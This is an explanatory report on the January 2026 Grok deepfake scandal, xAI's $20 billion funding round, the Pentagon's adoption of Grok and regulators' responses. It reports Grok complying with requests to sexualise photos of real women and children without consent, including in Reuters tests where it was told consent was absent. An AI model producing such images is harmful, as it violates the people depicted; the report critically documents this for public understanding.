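# xAI's $20 billion funding round and the Pentagon's adoption of Grok during the January 2026 deepfake scandal

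## The Grok image scandal and the two deals: what happened and when

In January 2026 users of the social network X got Grok, an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures, which Grok posted publicly. On 6 January, a week into the surge of these pictures, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from private investors. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot over the weekend of 10–11 January. On 12 January Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

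### Who owned what

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and other leading AI laboratories, which had started years earlier. xAI released Grok the same year. Grok is both a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. People use the chatbot through its own app and website or on X, formerly Twitter, where anyone can address its public account. Musk bought Twitter in 2022. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

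In January 2026, xAI both made the image model and owned X, the network where the pictures appeared. News reports were often unclear about this. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, wrongly called X the parent company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, did not acquire xAI until 2 February 2026. People familiar with that deal put xAI's value at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

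### How users made the pictures

A user replied to a photo that someone else had posted on X, tagged the Grok account and asked for a change of clothing. Grok posted an edited picture in the same thread, where anyone could see it. The result was a nonconsensual sexualised image, meaning a picture in which software has undressed a real person or posed them sexually without their consent.

*Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, describes the case of Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing back.

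Most targets, like her, were not public figures. *Grok Unleashed*, a study by Bouchaud (2026) for the nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 pictures that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, and only 6% showed public figures. The study also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the same week. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those, someone other than the original poster was addressing Grok. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Because the rest included plain questions, the reply figures describe general use of the account and don't measure how many of the edits were hostile.

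xAI had made all this easy. In summer 2025 it gave its image generator, Grok Imagine, a "spicy" mode for adult content. In December it merged its editing tools into X, and on Christmas Day Musk promoted an "Edit Image" button that appeared when a user hovered over a picture. The user needed no permission from whoever had posted the picture, and X sent that person no notice, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). The service was free, up to a daily limit.

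Rival chatbots could also edit images, but they refused such requests. When Bloomberg tried ChatGPT, it replied that it could not put real people into sexualised clothing. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, traced the difference to decisions xAI made in 2025, when Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. The company had originally told the workers who label its training material to skip sexual content, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that rule for some of them. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring, and guessed that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

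The safeguards around the model were also weak. For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had two or three people, and three senior staff with safety duties announced their departures in early December. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's own filters caught child abuse material mainly by matching it against a database of known pictures, which would not include a newly edited one. Much of this comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's questions.

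Grok could undress people well before December. A post in June complaining about it drew more than 27 million views. The images reached more people from the turn of the year, and Musk contributed to that. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok put out 311,762 images on X in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December.

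### How many there were

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) gave the first count, which covered only ten minutes of public requests on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people into bikinis. Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, then tracked the Grok account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour over the same period.

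Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger and colleagues took their nine-day total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a firm that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images posted between 1 and 7 January, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, and applying that share to the full total gives 1.8 million.

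The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 of those as probably showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the full set, these counts give an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

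The last digits of that estimate are not meaningful, and even the rounded figure of three million needs care. The CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at the prompts, as Engadget noted in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the total includes people Grok invented from a text description and women who asked for bikini pictures of themselves. The number of nonconsensual images on X was therefore lower, by an amount nobody has measured. The estimate also leaves out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, where the output was more explicit.

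The figure for children is the less certain of the two. With 101 cases in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged ages. Bouchaud, who manually reviewed the youngest-looking subjects, found 30 girls or very young women in minimal clothing among 20,000 images. At that rate, the CCDH's total would include about 7,000 such images. The two samples cover different days and use different tests, so neither figure refutes the other. The evidence supports an estimate of at least thousands, and tens of thousands is plausible.

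The estimates of the hourly rate are fairly close: about 8,300 sexualised images from the Times, about 11,400 from the CCDH and 6,700 from Oh. Oh's other well-known figure, that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, fits less well. Combined with her hourly rate, it implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, but Tweet Binder's data give an average of 20,000, so she may have captured only part of the output. Even the lowest of the three hourly rates is unprecedented. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

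On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still up on X. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained accessible at its direct URL.

### What X and Musk said

xAI met press enquiries with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The nearest thing to a statement in the first days was an apology in Grok's name for a picture, posted on 28 December, of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16 in sexualised clothing. But a user had prompted Grok to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) made clear. A chatbot will apologise for nearly anything on request, so the text is no admission by the company, and the line in it about xAI reviewing the matter carries no weight either. Another post from the Grok account, about "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent fixing, may be of the same kind, though Fatimah (2026),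 in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, and others reported it as a response to the complaints.

On 3 January, X's safety team blamed users for the illegal material and promised to remove it and suspend the accounts responsible. The team announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

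In his best-known statement, on 14 January, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", as quoted in Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026). This denial is much narrower than it sounds. It covers only nakedness, while most of the pictures of children that researchers had documented on X showed them in swimwear, underwear or transparent clothes. It also leaves out adults and concerns what Musk knew rather than what Grok had made.

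A week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child sexual abuse online, had announced that its researchers had seen topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum whose users said Grok had made them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) relies on those users' claims for the link to Grok, so it isn't proof, but it does make Musk's "zero" an unreliable account of what Grok had produced.

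Musk added that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes get around this. The requests that Bouchaud found under one teenager's photo were short instructions in ordinary English, some of them grossly sexual. None involved hacking, and Grok carried out all of them.

### The restrictions, and what testers found afterwards

On 9 January (8 January in the Times account), xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, apparently because people who have given their card details are easier to trace. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan (2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*) that users could get around this with false details and temporary payment methods, and that it did not limit the model itself. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had turned the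 making of unlawful images into "a premium service". Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the separate Grok app still generated images for free.

The second set of measures, on 14 January, restricted what the images could show. X's safety team said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user, paying or not. DW also quoted a promise to block such images in places where they are illegal.

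This mostly worked on X itself. About half the images in Bouchaud's first sample had shown people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). A paywall alone would reduce the number of images but not the share that were sexual, so xAI had probably begun to filter requests before it announced anything. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

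AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who looked like minors. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the most careful test of whether Grok respected consent. Nine reporters gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that they meant to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request.

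The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January and got 29 images from 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82%. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything between the tests. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't bear on Musk's claim about illegal material. They do show that two weeks after the announcement, a user who said there was no consent could usually still get the image, though he could not have Grok post it under the victim's own photo.

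### The two deals

Private companies such as xAI raise money in rounds, which are labelled by letter. On 6 January, xAI (2026) announced that it had completed its Series E, its fifth lettered round of selling preferred shares. Holders of preferred shares usually get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. A company's valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price investors paid for their shares. A litigation accrual is a probable loss from legal claims that a company records in its accounts, sometimes long before a court rules.

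xAI had aimed for $15 billion and raised $20 billion. Its announcement listed Grok Imagine's editing among the achievements of 2025 and left out the scandal. On the same day Nikita Bier, X's head of product, posted that X had just had its highest engagement ever, also without mentioning the images. Downloads of the Grok app rose too. From 1 to 19 January they ran 72% above the same days in December, by the market research firm Sensor Tower's count, though nobody can say how many of the new users came for the undressing.

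The Pentagon announced the other deal before the scandal, on 22 December 2025. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the War Department, had agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its internal website where staff use commercial AI models. The site had opened that month with Google's Gemini. Grok was to run there at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's security accreditation for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys and oversees AI systems for the Pentagon, and the General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government. The contract term "any lawful use", or "all lawful use", means that the supplier may not forbid any military use that the law allows.

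At SpaceX's site in Texas on 12 January, Hegseth thanked Musk and said that Grok would "go live later this month" on GenAI.mil, according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about Grok's troubles, the Associated Press reported in *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (WYSU, 2026). Grok went live in late summer, according to Fortune's 1 September report on the launch (2026).

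The Pentagon signed in December, nine days before the surge, so it chose Grok before the January pictures appeared. Hegseth then decided to continue despite them, which was in some ways easier than choosing Grok after the scandal would have been. Grok's record was not clean even when the Pentagon signed, because in July 2025 it had posted antisemitic comments that appeared to praise Hitler.

Many news reports of the funding round and the speech are dated the next day. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) logs regulators' actions during the same weeks.

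| Date | The images | The money and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | | The Pentagon announces its agreement with xAI to put Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 25 December | Musk promotes the "Edit Image" button on X | |
| 28 December | Grok posts a sexualised picture of two young girls | |
| 31 December | Musk shares a picture of himself in a bikini; requests surge | |
| 2 January 2026 | Reuters counts 102 bikini requests in ten minutes; Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate | |
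| 3 January | X's safety team blames users | |
| 5–6 January | Oh counts about 6,700 sexualised images an hour | |
| 6 January | X's head of product reports record engagement | xAI announces the $20 billion Series E |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| 9 January | xAI limits image generation on X to paying users | |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
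| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opens a formal investigation of X | Hegseth says that Grok will go live on GenAI.mil within the month |
| 14 January | X bars the Grok account from undressing real people; Musk says "literally zero"; California's governor calls for an investigation of xAI | |
| 14–16 January | Grok produces sexualised images for 45 of 55 Reuters prompts | |
| 22 January | The New York Times and the CCDH publish their estimates | |
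| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation of X | |
| 27–28 January | Grok produces sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts | |
| 31 January | | Hegseth's month ends without Grok on GenAI.mil |

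## How the $20 billion round was assembled and what investors knew

Most of the money in xAI's Series E came in before the surge of sexualised images. xAI had issued $13.5 billion of the new shares by 31 December, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX filed this prospectus in June, four months after it took over xAI. It contains many figures that xAI kept private in January, because a company must disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public.

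### From $10 billion to $20 billion

Reports of new funding for xAI began in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deal, who named three investors: the American private investment firm Valor, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and Saudi prince Al Waleed bin Talal's company Kingdom Holding. xAI was also seeking $3.5 billion of debt to expand its data centres.

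In November CNBC reported that xAI was raising $15 billion in a Series E, and Musk called the report "false". About a week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that xAI was in advanced talks to raise the same amount in new equity at a valuation of $230 billion. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, had outlined the terms to investors. Musk may have objected only to the valuation, which earlier reports had put at $200 billion. Either way, his denial was not reliable evidence that there was no round.

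It was unclear at first whether the $230 billion valuation was "pre-money", meaning before the new cash is added, or "post-money", which includes it. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk-Backed xAI's $15 Billion Series E Deadline Reportedly Extended* (2025), citing CNBC, gave it as pre-money. In that case, xAI would be worth $245 billion after a $15 billion round or $250 billion after a $20 billion round.

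According to the same report, xAI had given investors an extra week, until 19 December, to secure their share. It probably did so because more investors wanted to join, rather than because demand was weak, since the round ended up a third larger than its target.

The prospectus gives the price of a Series E share as $75.46, roughly double the $36.56 that Series D investors had paid earlier in 2025. SpaceX lists no series priced between the two, so the investors that Bloomberg described in September probably became the first buyers of the Series E. This fits Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), which describes the investment as months in the making.

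xAI had also settled the size by the end of the year. It had authorised 265 million Series E shares by 31 December, and at $75.46 each they come to almost exactly $20 billion. An authorised number is only a ceiling, and a company can fail to sell all of it. Still, xAI had evidently decided on $20 billion before Musk shared his bikini picture or at the latest on the same day.

The January announcement gave the total and a list of investors, but not the valuation, the amount each investor put in, or how much of the $20 billion was debt. According to the prospectus, xAI issued another 78 million preferred shares for $5.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on top of the $13.5 billion. SpaceX does not name the series, but the price works out at about $75 a share, so these were almost certainly Series E shares as well. The two batches total $19.4 billion, which means the round consisted almost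 entirely of shares. xAI also borrowed heavily in the same months, but separately from the round. How many shares each investor bought is still mostly unknown.

### Who invested, and what each stood to gain

Several of the investors also did business with xAI, and for some of them that business was worth more than the shares.

Nvidia makes the chips xAI uses to train Grok. According to Bloomberg, it had planned to invest as much as $2 billion, enough for less than 1% of the company. Its interest as a supplier was far larger. xAI and X together spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment in the first three months of 2026, and if only about a quarter of that went to Nvidia, the chipmaker took in as much in sales as it had planned to invest. Only part of those sales would be profit, though, and if xAI failed, Nvidia would lose a customer as well as its stake. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI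 raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026) interpreted Musk's praise for Nvidia's new Rubin chip the day before the announcement as a hint that xAI would buy it. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, presumably had a similar motive on a smaller scale.

Valor was both a shareholder and, in effect, a lender. In November 2025 an xAI subsidiary sold AI hardware to Valor and immediately leased it back. Accountants call this a "failed sale-leaseback" and treat it as a loan secured on the hardware rather than a sale, because the seller keeps so much of the use of the equipment. Valor and xAI signed two more such leases, in January and April 2026. xAI's subsidiaries must pay $20.2 billion over the terms of the three leases, slightly more than the Series E raised.

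SpaceX recorded a debt of $5.4 billion for the January lease, against total payments of $6.6 billion. The difference of about $1.3 billion is roughly what Valor and its backers earn from the deal, not counting what the chips are worth at the end. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees the payments, so a scandal would threaten this income only if it left the whole group unable to pay.

Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Funds linked to him held 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares in May 2026, though he disclaims ownership of the shares beyond his financial interest in them. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* highlighted the leases as investors were looking more closely at how Musk's companies overlap.

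xAI's list of investors included two from Gulf states: the Qatar Investment Authority, which Bloomberg had already named in September, and MGX, an AI investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company that builds AI data centres, reportedly put in $3 billion, but neither xAI's announcement nor the prospectus confirms this. The announcement does not name HUMAIN, although it mentions unnamed "other key partners", and the prospectus lists the Series E shares without their buyers. The figure is possible, since $3 billion would buy about 40 million shares at the Series E price, or half of those issued in early 2026. If the report is right, HUMAIN made the largest known investment in the round. All three would get a stake in an American AI laboratory, and HUMAIN might also get a tenant for its data centres.

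Fidelity, Baron Capital and StepStone manage other people's money and had no known supply deals with xAI. They stood to gain if the shares rose. They had the fewest other reasons to stay, so their view of the scandal would be the most interesting, but the amounts they invested are not public.

Tesla was not on the January list. On 16 January it signed a letter agreement to buy $2 billion of Series E shares, subject to regulatory approval. By the time the waiting period ended, xAI's shares had been converted into SpaceX shares in the merger, so SpaceX issued Tesla 3.8 million of its own shares on 12 March. Tesla would have received the same number if it had bought 26.5 million xAI shares at $75.46 each and exchanged them at the merger rate of 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share.

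Tesla's money seems to have come on top of the $20 billion, since xAI had room for only about 8 million more shares under its year-end ceiling. Tesla also sold xAI $506 million of Megapack batteries in 2025 and another $269 million in April 2026, and Grok's voice assistant runs in Tesla's cars. Musk is Tesla's chief executive and owned about 20% of it. Another of his companies, SpaceX, had already bought about $2 billion of xAI's Series D shares in 2025.

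### How long $20 billion lasts

Bloomberg's *Musk’s AI Funding Hunt Reshapes His Empire, From Tesla to SpaceX* (2026) called the cost of developing AI "staggering". The prospectus makes it possible to quantify that cost, because SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment.

In 2025 the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion, much of it from X, and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Sacra, a research site on private companies, estimates that xAI's revenue without X's advertising was running at only about $500 million a year at the end of 2025. The segment also spent $12.7 billion on capital goods, mainly data centres and their chips.

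The simplest calculation adds the loss to the capital spending. That gives $19.1 billion a year, and $20 billion lasts just under 13 months.

This overstates the need, because part of the loss is depreciation. xAI pays for a chip when it buys it, but its accounts spread the cost as an expense over the five or six years the chip is expected to be useful. Adding the loss to the capital spending therefore counts the cost of chips twice, first as a purchase and then as depreciation. Without the $3.6 billion of depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent for assets such as brands), the need falls to $15.5 billion and the money lasts about 15 months.

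Staff shares are another expense that uses no cash. Taking them out as well gives the figures below.

| AI segment, $ million | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 6,355 | 2,469 |
| Less depreciation and amortisation | 3,568 | 1,493 |
| Less pay in shares | 1,063 | 378 |
| Operating loss in cash, roughly | 1,724 | 598 |
| Plus capital spending | 12,727 | 7,723 |
| Cash needed | 14,451 | 8,321 |
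| How long $20 billion lasts at this rate | about 17 months | about 7 months |

The $20 billion round, one of the largest private funding rounds on record, would cover about seven months of xAI's spending at its early 2026 rate. In both periods, roughly 90% of the spending went to capital goods rather than day-to-day losses. xAI could in principle have postponed those purchases, but only by falling further behind OpenAI and the other laboratories it was trying to catch.

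The estimate is rough and leaves out interest and unpaid bills. Interest cost the combined company $1.9 billion in 2025, most of it apparently on debts of X and xAI, and counting it would shorten the 17 months by about two. At the end of March, SpaceX owed $10.6 billion across all its businesses for property and equipment it had already bought, up from $0.6 billion a year earlier. The Valor leases, however, brought in cash that made the $20 billion last longer.

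xAI therefore had to keep going back for more. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* lists share sales in May 2024, December 2024 and June 2025, or one about every six months. A company in this position can't easily wait for a scandal to pass before it next asks for money. That gave xAI a strong reason to announce the round on schedule and leave the images out of the announcement.

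The accounts for the first quarter of 2026 also give a first indication of whether the scandal hurt the business. Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while advertising revenue fell by $100 million, or 23%. SpaceX attributes the fall to rebuilding X's advertising system, which briefly interrupted sales. That may be the whole explanation, but it is the company's own, and the figures do not show how many advertisers left or held back because of the images.

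### Did investors ignore the scandal?

Investors committed most of the money before they had seen what Grok was doing. Birchall gave them the valuation in November, and the extended deadline passed on 19 December, six days before Musk promoted the "Edit Image" button. On 31 December, the day the requests surged, investors already held about 70% of the shares that xAI would sell by the time of the merger. The estimates that put the number of images in the millions came out more than two weeks after xAI declared the round complete.

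The remaining $5.9 billion is harder to judge. xAI issued these shares between 1 January and the merger on 2 February, while the scandal was in the news. The buyers paid the same price as everyone else, but many of them had probably signed in December. An investor who has signed a purchase agreement usually has to go through with it unless something drastic happens to the company, and a week of bad headlines would be unlikely to qualify. Without the signing dates, it is impossible to tell how many buyers were still free to decide in January.

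No investor is known to have withdrawn. This is only limited evidence that none did, because an investor who dropped out quietly in the first days of January would have left no public trace, and an oversubscribed round could have replaced the money.

Tesla and Valor made the clearest commitments after the images spread. Tesla signed its letter agreement two days after Musk's "literally zero" statement. Valor and xAI amended their January lease on 18 February and signed the next one in April. Both companies certainly knew about the scandal. But they were also the least independent of the investors, because Musk ran Tesla and a SpaceX director ran Valor, so their decisions are weak evidence of what an outsider would have done.

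The named investors seem to have said nothing in public about the images. DFJ Growth is a venture capital firm that owns SpaceX shares, and its co-founder Randy Glein joined SpaceX's board in February 2026. The firm posted a short promotional notice of the round, which repeated xAI's announcement and Musk's thanks to investors for their "faith in our company". Nobody would expect such a notice to discuss safety. Funds of this kind rarely publicly criticise a company they have just invested in, whatever they say to its managers in private, so their silence is weak evidence of indifference.

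In December, when investors could still choose freely, they could not have foreseen the scale of the January scandal, but Grok's comments about Hitler, its "spicy" mode and the June complaint that it undressed people were all public. On 5 December, while the round was still open, the European Commission fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million under its law on online platforms, over matters unrelated to images. Anyone about to invest hundreds of millions of dollars could have asked what stopped Grok from undressing real people and how many staff worked on the problem. Some may have asked before agreeing to pay twice the Series D price.

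Series E investors also had some protection as preferred shareholders, because their $75.46 a share ranked ahead of the ordinary shares. At the end of 2025, X and xAI owed lenders about $22 billion, and preferred shareholders had claims of about $37.5 billion, including the shares issued in January. A sale of xAI for $60 billion, about a quarter of its valuation, would have covered both. Leaving aside smaller creditors, xAI could therefore have lost roughly three-quarters of its value before Series E investors lost any of their original stake in a sale. Fines and lawsuits over the images would have had to be enormous to cause such a loss. An investor could find the scandal serious, even disgusting, and still conclude that it posed little danger to the investment.

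### The merger at $250 billion

Bloomberg reported that SpaceX's takeover priced xAI at $250 billion, $20 billion above the November figure. The increase at first seems to show that a month of scandal had not reduced xAI's value.

The increase is only the cash from the round, since xAI was worth $230 billion before the $20 billion came in. In the merger, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and eligible staff could instead take cash at $75.46 a share, exactly the Series E price. The merger therefore reused a price that investors had agreed to before the images spread, so citing it as a second piece of evidence would count the Series E twice.

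No independent buyer accepted the $250 billion price either. Musk had majority voting control of both companies, so SpaceX accounted for the merger as a reorganisation under common control. It carried over xAI's assets at their existing book values and recorded no new goodwill (the amount by which a buyer's price exceeds the value of the assets it gets). SpaceX never recorded the $250 billion in its accounts as a purchase price, which it would have had to do, and later justify, if it had bought an unrelated company.

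SpaceX paid mostly in its own shares, so the dollar figure depends on what those shares were worth. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and gave xAI's owners about a fifth of the combined company. They would have received the same fifth if both valuations had been doubled or halved. SpaceX shareholders who owned no xAI stock had a reason to resist, because any overpayment for xAI came partly out of their stake. They could not have stopped the deal, however, because Musk had voting control.

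SpaceX did pay $2.9 billion in cash for some xAI shares at $75.46 each, mostly to current and former staff. But here too, Musk's side both set the price and paid it. Outsiders would not set a price until SpaceX's stock market listing.

Within weeks of the announcement, the merger had given the Series E investors shares in a company that also owned Starlink, the satellite internet business, whose segment made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. These replaced their shares in a company that lost billions. The investors gave up the right to be repaid first, but their investment now depended much less on Grok. It is not publicly known whether any of them knew in December that the merger was coming.

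SpaceX was able to borrow at a much lower rate than xAI had. In June 2025 xAI had sold bonds that paid 12.5% interest. Its debts were so large that taking them on put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line until the banks granted a waiver on 2 March. That same day SpaceX took out a $20 billion bank loan, on which it was paying about 4.6% at the end of the month. It used the loan to clear the old debts of X and xAI, which cost $18.9 billion, including $1.2 billion in penalties for early repayment. The banks were outsiders lending after the scandal, but they were lending against the whole of SpaceX rather than xAI alone.

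## What regulators, prosecutors and courts did

By early December 2026, eleven months after the images spread, no authority is known to have fined xAI or X over them, and no court is known to have decided whether either company was liable. More than ten governments and regulators had taken some formal step. Much of the delay is due to ordinary procedure. Several of the laws were also written for social networks, which makes them easier to apply to X than to xAI, the company that made the model.

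### Ofcom

Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of the company that provides X.

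The Act covers the pictures Grok posted on X, because other users could see them. It barely covers Grok's own app and website. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the bot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Grok can generate pornography, so Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, which are meant to keep children from seeing it. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images, which include abuse images of children.

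This is a serious gap, since the app's output was more explicit than what Grok posted on X. Criminal law fills part of it. Britain already banned possession of sexual images of children, including artificial ones, and on 6 February it also became illegal there to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. But those offences apply mainly to users, and prosecutors have to find each one.

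In October Ofcom narrowed its case against X. It had identified a fault that, under certain conditions, made some pornography on X visible to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography without making any findings on it. The investigation of the Grok images continues, because intimate images and child abuse material both come under the illegal-content duties that remain in the case. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the regulator was still gathering evidence and planned another update before the end of the year. It had not yet issued provisional findings, to which X would have a right to reply before any final decision.

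The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is roughly what a company earns worldwide from the service the Act regulates, so revenue from SpaceX's rockets and Starlink should not count. X and xAI together had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's prospectus, and 10% of that is $320 million, or about £240 million at $1.33 to the pound. Sacra estimates that xAI's own business brought in about $500 million. If so, X's revenue was nearer $2.7 billion, and the maximum fine based on X alone is about £200 million.

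A £240 million fine would be very large for a British regulator to impose, but it would equal less than four days of what xAI and X were spending in early 2026, about $92 million a day.

Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that this is slow because Ofcom can start the process only while a breach is continuing, and because even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. X's changes of 14 January therefore made a block harder to obtain, although Ofcom could still fine the company for what happened before them.

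In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The measures may prevent a repeat of the January scandal but will not decide the case about it.

### The European Commission

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms, including X, to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission enforces it. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January it announced an investigation. The case was still undecided on 3 December, so the order will expire before the case ends unless the Commission extends it.

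X's own risk reports may be the strongest evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of the three annual reports it had produced under the DSA. In one of them, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because the chatbot is either part of X or a system related to it.

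If the Commission agrees, it can prove this breach without establishing how many images Grok made or who consented to them, because it only has to check whether the reports assess Grok. X could argue that another company makes Grok, but this would be a weak defence for any period after March 2025, when X and xAI had the same owner and Grok was answering users inside X.

A DSA fine can reach 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, or about $190 million based on the $3.2 billion figure. The maximum would be higher if the Commission included turnover from other parts of SpaceX.

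The Commission was never likely to reach a decision on Grok in 2026, and it is unlikely to reach one soon. It opened proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024 and did not issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, preliminary findings about Grok would come in the second half of 2028. However, one case is a poor basis for a forecast, and child abuse images are easier to prove illegal than misleading advertisements.

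An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week as the Meta findings. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs another law when it has yet to enforce the DSA. The objection is fair for the pictures on X, which the DSA already covered. The ban is more useful against Grok's own app, because it applies to AI tools whether or not a platform spreads what they make.

### The data protection authorities

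Data protection law applies to xAI more directly than the Online Safety Act does. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and a company that edits one is processing that data, whether the result appears on a social network or only on one user's phone.

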